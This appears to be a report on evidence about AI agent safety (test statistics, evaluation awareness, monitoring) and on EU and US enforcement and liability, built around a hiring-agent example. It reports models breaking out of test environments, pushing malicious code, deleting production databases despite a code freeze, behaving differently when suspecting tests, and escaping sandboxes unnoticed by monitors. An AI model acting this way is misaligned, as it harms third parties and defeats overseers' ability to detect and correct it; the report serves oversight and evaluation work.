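The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model tried to get malicious code accepted into a real person's software project. AISI (2026) reported no harm to anyone and paused its riskiest tests for about two months.

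| Case | The limit | What should have enforced it | How the breach came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | The prompt stated that there was no internet access | Network isolation, which a misconfiguration left open | Searches of old transcripts, about seven months late for the oldest case |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | An isolated test environment | The isolation itself, which had a previously unknown flaw | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July |
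| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | The remit of the task | Tighter internet controls and live monitoring, which AISI added afterwards | AISI identified it in July and reported it in August |

Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). The problem extends beyond one developer or one testing partner.

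All these models had instructions to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and a recruitment agent has no reason to break into a server. But agents have also exceeded their limits in ordinary business use. Bisconti and colleagues cite reports that a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and companies, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. They also cite a report that an agent running on Claude deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. In the Replit case the freeze was a stated limit, but the agent evidently still had the access it needed to delete the database.

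### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the recruitment company runs its agent through 3,000 test applications, and it never sends a rejection without approval. By the 3/*n* rule mentioned earlier, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. The rule follows from a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is

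(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A failure rate above 0.1% would have made 3,000 clean runs quite unlikely, so the company can reasonably rule out a higher rate. It cannot rule out 0.1% itself, which would mean 1,000 unapproved rejections in a million tasks.

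| Independent runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Small test sets are less informative than they look. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If an agent fails once in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 0.16%. Fixing the fault and rerunning only the failed case does not bring the bound back down, because the fixed agent is a different version that has been tested far fewer times.

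The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and test runs rarely are. The company might reach 3,000 by running 60 invented applications 50 times each. If the agent nearly always treats the same application in the same way, the repeats add almost nothing, so the company has in effect tested 60 cases and the bound is about 5%. Four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents came from a single exercise and hit the same company because it shared its name with the fictional target. Counting them as four separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate how much they reveal about other exercises.

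Failures in real use are also linked. Every employer's copy of the agent may run on the same model, so one bad update from the supplier can affect all of them on the same day. An average rate of, say, 1,000 expected failures per million tasks doesn't show that they could all happen in one afternoon.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the test cases resemble the tasks the agent will meet. That assumption fails when, for example, applicants try to trick the agent. Real tasks can also last much longer than tests, and mistakes can build on each other. The conditions that cause a failure may also be missing from the test set. For example, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, and nothing in its pre-release checks pointed to what happened.

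Anthropic's figures show how much the measured rate of harm depends on the cases chosen. Its first search found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%. When it later simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The lower rate averages over many models and exercises, most of which probably gave the model no reason or no way to leave its environment, while the higher rate comes from a single situation built to reproduce the failure. A provider could accurately report only the lower rate, but a customer whose use resembled the simulation would learn nothing useful from it.

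An assessor should therefore ask how many distinct situations the tests covered, and where those situations came from, before looking at the number of runs. For the recruitment agent, 3,000 varied applications from several employers are much better evidence than 100,000 variations on one CV.

### Models that suspect a test

A realistic test can still mislead if the model notices that it is a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended).

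Because the model suspected a test in 96% of cases, there is very little evidence about how it acts when it has no such suspicion. The 96% is not a rate of misbehaviour, and it does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better. If the same proportion held for the recruitment company's 3,000 clean runs, only 120 of them would show how the agent behaves when it does not suspect a test. If suspicion also makes the agent more careful, only those 120 runs resemble ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%, or 25,000 failures in a million tasks.

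Nobody knows how much models' behaviour changes in practice when they recognise that they are being tested. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model that appears cooperative in tests might collect credentials or resist shutdown once in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

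A model can also behave worse when it suspects its surroundings are fake, because it may conclude that its actions harm nobody. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, each time after stating that the environment was simulated. Since they were right, the result is arguably no evidence of how they would treat real people.

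That argument is weak, because Mythos 5 made the same statement on the real internet. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. It reports similar results in models from other companies, and recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Providers should follow this advice, since a customer's system may also look artificial to a model, and an agent that mistakes it for a simulation could do real damage.

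Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. The improvement may come from training or from models noticing that they are in a test. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more exercises on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test it had held back. This suggests that training explains part of the improvement, but it cannot show how the models act when they don't suspect a test.

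A provider can reduce the problem by building tests from real records, as far as data protection law allows, and by connecting the agent to the same software that customers use. It can also compare runs in which the model's output mentions a test with runs in which it does not. This comparison will miss cases where signs of a test affect the model's actions but don't appear in its output. Controls outside the model avoid the problem entirely. For example, a mail server can block every rejection email that lacks a recorded approval, whether or not the agent treats the applicant as real.

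### What monitoring in real use adds

Monitoring covers real users, real data and many more tasks than any test, so it can find rare failures and situations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's monitored completions, and that these actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal.

A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them to finish a task. If each completion had a 0.01% chance of containing an unwanted action, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one. A provider that quotes a rate per completion should therefore also give the rate per task.

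The more serious limitation is that monitoring counts only the breaches the monitor catches. If it catches a share *d* of all breaches, then *n* tasks without an alarm give an upper bound on the breach rate of about 3/(*n* × *d*). If the recruitment agent completes a million tasks without an alarm and the monitor catches half of all breaches, the bound is about 6 in a million. But if the monitor cannot recognise a particular kind of breach, *d* is zero for that kind, and the absence of alarms is no evidence of how often it occurs.

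Anthropic found such a gap when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that everything was simulated and the monitors also treated this as true. Anthropic calls this concerning and is working on it.

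Monitors that look only at actions can also miss escapes. In one AISI experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox under such a monitor. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives results for the least protected sandbox. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts (about 16% of all its runs), compared with less than 15% of attempts for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so the ones it missed were mostly simpler.

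Reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions would help, but this may become less useful. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any steps, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model that can do more work without writing it down leaves less for a monitor to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

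Monitoring can also come too late to help the person affected. Anthropic's review did not find a January breach until August. With a similar delay, a rejected applicant would have lost the job long before anyone found the error. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes the institute made before it resumed most of its tests. For the recruitment agent, a monitor that can hold an email before it goes out is much more useful than one that reviews the logs at the end of the month.

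To find out what its monitor misses, a provider has to examine tasks that raised no alarm. It could draw 3,000 of them at random each year and have experienced recruiters check every action. If the reviewers could reliably recognise breaches and found none, the provider could put an upper bound of 0.1% on the breach rate among unflagged tasks. Lowering that bound to 0.001% would require checking 300,000 tasks, which few providers could afford. For the most harmful actions, having the software block them is cheaper.

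## Enforcement and liability

A provider's test results, logs and risk management file normally stay with the provider until an authority or court demands them. Suppose a rejected job applicant asks an employer for her personal data in the spring of 2028 and finds a score next to her name. The employer uses an office agent that its provider launched that January and sells as low-risk. The provider registered the agent under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, claiming it only files CVs in a searchable database. The applicant complains to an authority, which suspects that the agent ranks candidates.

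### Who investigates

Each member state has market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, governments must assign oversight of AI used in migration, justice and law enforcement to the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, but recruitment is not on that list. Financial supervisors investigate AI that banks use in direct connection with financial services. The financial supervisor is therefore responsible for a bank's credit-scoring tool but not its hiring agent, which the ordinary market surveillance authority handles.

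The national equality body may know more about hiring discrimination than the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendments, a body that enforces fundamental rights has to request AI Act documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider if necessary. Recital 36 in the Official Journal of the European Union preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to ask a company directly.

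### What the authority may demand

The provider of a high-risk system must answer an authority's reasoned request with all the information and documents needed to demonstrate conformity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21*. It must also provide access to the logs it controls. Article 74 adds access to the training, validation and testing data sets, remotely if appropriate. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

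The provider in this case denies that its agent is high-risk and could object that neither article applies, but that would not stop the investigation. The provider must hand over its written assessment of the exemption on request. The EU's general market surveillance regulation, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also applies to every AI system the Act covers, and it lets an authority demand compliance documents, inspect premises, and acquire a product under a cover identity to examine it. The authority's best first step is probably to take out an ordinary subscription, give the agent sixty invented CVs and see whether it ranks them, because the provider cannot prepare for this test.

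A ranking would show only what the agent can do. To establish its intended purpose, the authority would also need the manual, the website and the sales material.

Source code may add little to an investigation, since the agent's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions, its permissions and the underlying model. If another company owns the model and the authority cannot get the information it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days under *Article 75*.

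### Reclassifying the agent

The European Commission's *Article 80* page sets out the procedure for a provider that has wrongly claimed an exemption. The authority evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, even though the guidelines do not bind a court. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance.

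Article 80 provides for fines if a provider fails to comply by the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. The second ground requires evidence of motive. An internal message such as "call it filing, or we will need a conformity assessment" would be strong evidence, whereas a detailed assessment that reached a defensible but wrong conclusion would help the provider.

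Many office agents will not fit the Article 80 procedure neatly, because their providers will have maintained that recruitment is outside the intended purpose rather than claimed an exemption. Article 80(1) refers only to systems that a provider classified as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)", though the article's heading is broader. An authority can instead use Article 79, which covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider's materials do exclude recruitment, the authority may find that the employer has become the provider and direct its order to the employer.

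### Corrections and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, an authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days. A provider that has never kept a risk management file can hardly write one, test for age bias and complete a conformity assessment in three weeks, so its realistic options are to remove the CV functions or withdraw the agent. Article 80 lets the authority set the first deadline, so a provider that claimed an exemption may get longer.

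The provider must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, even if only one country's authority investigated. If it does not, that authority must restrict or ban the agent on its own market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must ensure appropriate restrictions in their own countries.

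An authority can also ban a system if the provider does not correct missing technical documentation or registration, according to *Article 83*. It can require measures against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*.

For breaches of a provider's high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two figures and small and medium-sized ones the lower. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat above the usual size limits for small business. In these examples, each company's staff numbers also fit its category:

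| Provider's annual turnover | Size | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | Small or medium-sized | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| €120 million | Small mid-cap | €3.6 million | €3.6 million (previously €15 million) |
| €2 billion | Large | €60 million | €60 million |

A withdrawal order would probably threaten a small company with one product more than the fine would. *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited practices. The concession for small mid-caps does not cover these practices. Giving an authority false or misleading information carries a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

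The amendments also allow fines for companies that breach Article 25(2) or (4). An original provider can now be fined for withholding documentation from a customer that has become the provider, and a supplier can be fined for refusing the written agreement that the provider of a high-risk system needs.

### Before December 2027

If the applicant had complained in December 2026, the authority could have done much less. Articles 74, 79 and 80 formally apply, but the classification rule and the high-risk duties do not, so the authority cannot impose high-risk status. According to a recital reproduced by Springlex, the Article 79 procedure should also cover prohibited systems, and systems that both breach the transparency rules and present a risk, so those are the cases an authority can pursue now.

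| Step | Before 2 December 2027 | From that date |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents, inspect, or test the product under cover | Yes, to check duties that already apply | Yes |
| Demand the conformity file and logs (Article 21) | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Demand data sets or source code (Article 74) | In effect no | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Reclassify the agent (Article 80) | In effect no | Yes |
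| Order correction or withdrawal (Article 79) | For prohibited practices, and risky breaches of transparency rules | For high-risk breaches too |
| Impose fines (Article 99) | Mainly for prohibited practices, transparency breaches and false information | For high-risk breaches too |

An authority could act today if the agent wrote to applicants without disclosing that it was an AI system. It could also act if the agent inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, since the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace with narrow exceptions. If the agent secretly ranked CVs, it would breach neither rule, and an applicant would have to rely on data protection or equality law. Even in 2028, the authority would first have to establish when the provider put the agent on sale, because an agent on sale before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly.

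### When the AI Office takes over

The AI Office, rather than a national authority, has exclusive competence over the provider if the same company, or another in its corporate group, developed both the agent and its underlying model. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions for systems built on a group's own model include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

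The national authority can still send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. Within four months, the Office must either state that it intends to act or explain why it will not. Four months is a long wait when a provider may have to keep its logs for only six. The Office can order a provider to retain data, and in a case like this it should do so as soon as the request arrives.

The AI Office can demand access to the system, enter and seal business premises, question staff, and appoint outside experts. It can accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which ends the case unless the facts change, the company breaks the commitments, or the information it provided proves false. If a company obstructs an inspection or ignores an order, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about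 €1.4 million a day. The Office can also impose the €15 million or 3% fine for breaches of any applicable provision, including those not listed in Article 99(4).

The AI Office also enforces the separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers since 2 August 2026. Fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must consider commitments the developer made under a code of practice when it sets the amount.

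The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating models. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them. Whether an outside expert counts as independent depends partly on any contracts they had with AI providers during the previous 12 months.

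If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office, as a recruitment company might if its supplier refused to provide the required documentation.

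By early December 2026, the AI Office appeared to have published no decision finding a breach or imposing a fine under these powers. It may have sent unannounced requests or begun unannounced inquiries, and four months is a short time for such an investigation.

### Suing for compensation

Fines go to public budgets, so anyone injured by an agent needs a separate claim for compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Covington (2025) notes that the directive extends to AI and other software and covers psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text).

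The directive will not help most rejected applicants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data that people do not use professionally. A recital excludes claims based only on discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss. Rejected applicants must therefore rely mainly on equality, data protection or national liability law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

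The directive could apply if the recruitment agent emailed an applicant's medical note to everyone on the shortlist and she developed medically diagnosed depression. She would have to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court would consider how the company presented the product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse. A provider that excluded recruitment from the system's intended purpose may therefore avoid the high-risk duties but still be liable if that use was foreseeable.

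Liability can also continue after the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, for example because of an update or a missing security fix. Most providers of office agents run the software on their own servers and update it constantly, so few could argue that the product had left their control.

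### How many countries are ready

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had draft laws, seven were at an early stage, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more countries have probably finished since. If a country misses the deadline, the applicant generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

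The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to let claimants benefit more easily from the directive's presumptions, a change that may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the development-risk defence, under which a company escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

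### The risk management file in court

Once the applicant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the material in an understandable form, which may mean writing an explanation of its logs. The risk management file would be an obvious document to request.

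The file helps the provider if it contains evidence about what happened. Suppose it describes a software rule that lets the agent email documents only to the applicant who sent them. Test records confirm that the rule worked, and the log shows that a recruiter forwarded the medical note by hand. The provider then has a strong case that its product did not cause the harm. A record of 30,000 test emails without an error would help much less, because the court has to decide what happened to one email.

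The same file could hurt the provider's case if it records that engineers identified misdirected attachments as a hazard and proposed that rule, but managers rejected it to meet a launch date. The applicant does not have to prove carelessness, but the entry shows that the company foresaw the danger and had a safer design available. A provider of an agent might otherwise use the development-risk defence to argue that nobody could have predicted a particular sequence of actions, but the entry makes that defence almost hopeless.

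Keeping no file is a poor way to avoid this problem. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes similar rebuttable presumptions for the causal link between the defect and the damage. Courts can apply them where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect or causal link is likely. Proof may well be that difficult when an agent's behaviour depends on a model that the claimant cannot inspect. Companies also cannot always protect their risk discussions by routing them through in-house lawyers, since many member states do not treat those communications as privileged.

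Breaching a mandatory safety requirement also creates a presumption of defect if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. From December 2027, if the authority finds that the agent was high-risk all along and that its provider never assessed the risk of leaks, the applicant can use that finding in her lawsuit to argue for the presumption. Before then, lacking an Article 9 file is not a breach, but a provider that kept one would have better evidence.

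### The American route

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk duties. Federal and state authorities can instead pursue a company whose product does not do what the company claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, which are statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

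In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. In these reports, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

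Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

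The law applied in these chatbot cases also covers claims about agents and hiring tools. In 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision Technologies had no evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias, and the company settled. A recruitment company that advertised "bias-free ranking" in the United States, or promised that its agent never sends a rejection without approval, would take a similar risk. The authorities can act before December 2027 and without deciding whether the product belongs in a regulated category.

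A company that promises little is harder to pursue for deception. Deception is also harder to argue for rejected applicants, because the employer bought the agent and the applicants may never have seen its advertising. Unfairness fits their situation better. The FTC relied on it in 2023 against Rite Aid, alleging that the pharmacy chain's facial recognition had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. However, Rite Aid was the company using the system, and a provider could argue that the employer caused the applicants' injury by choosing to rely on the ranking.
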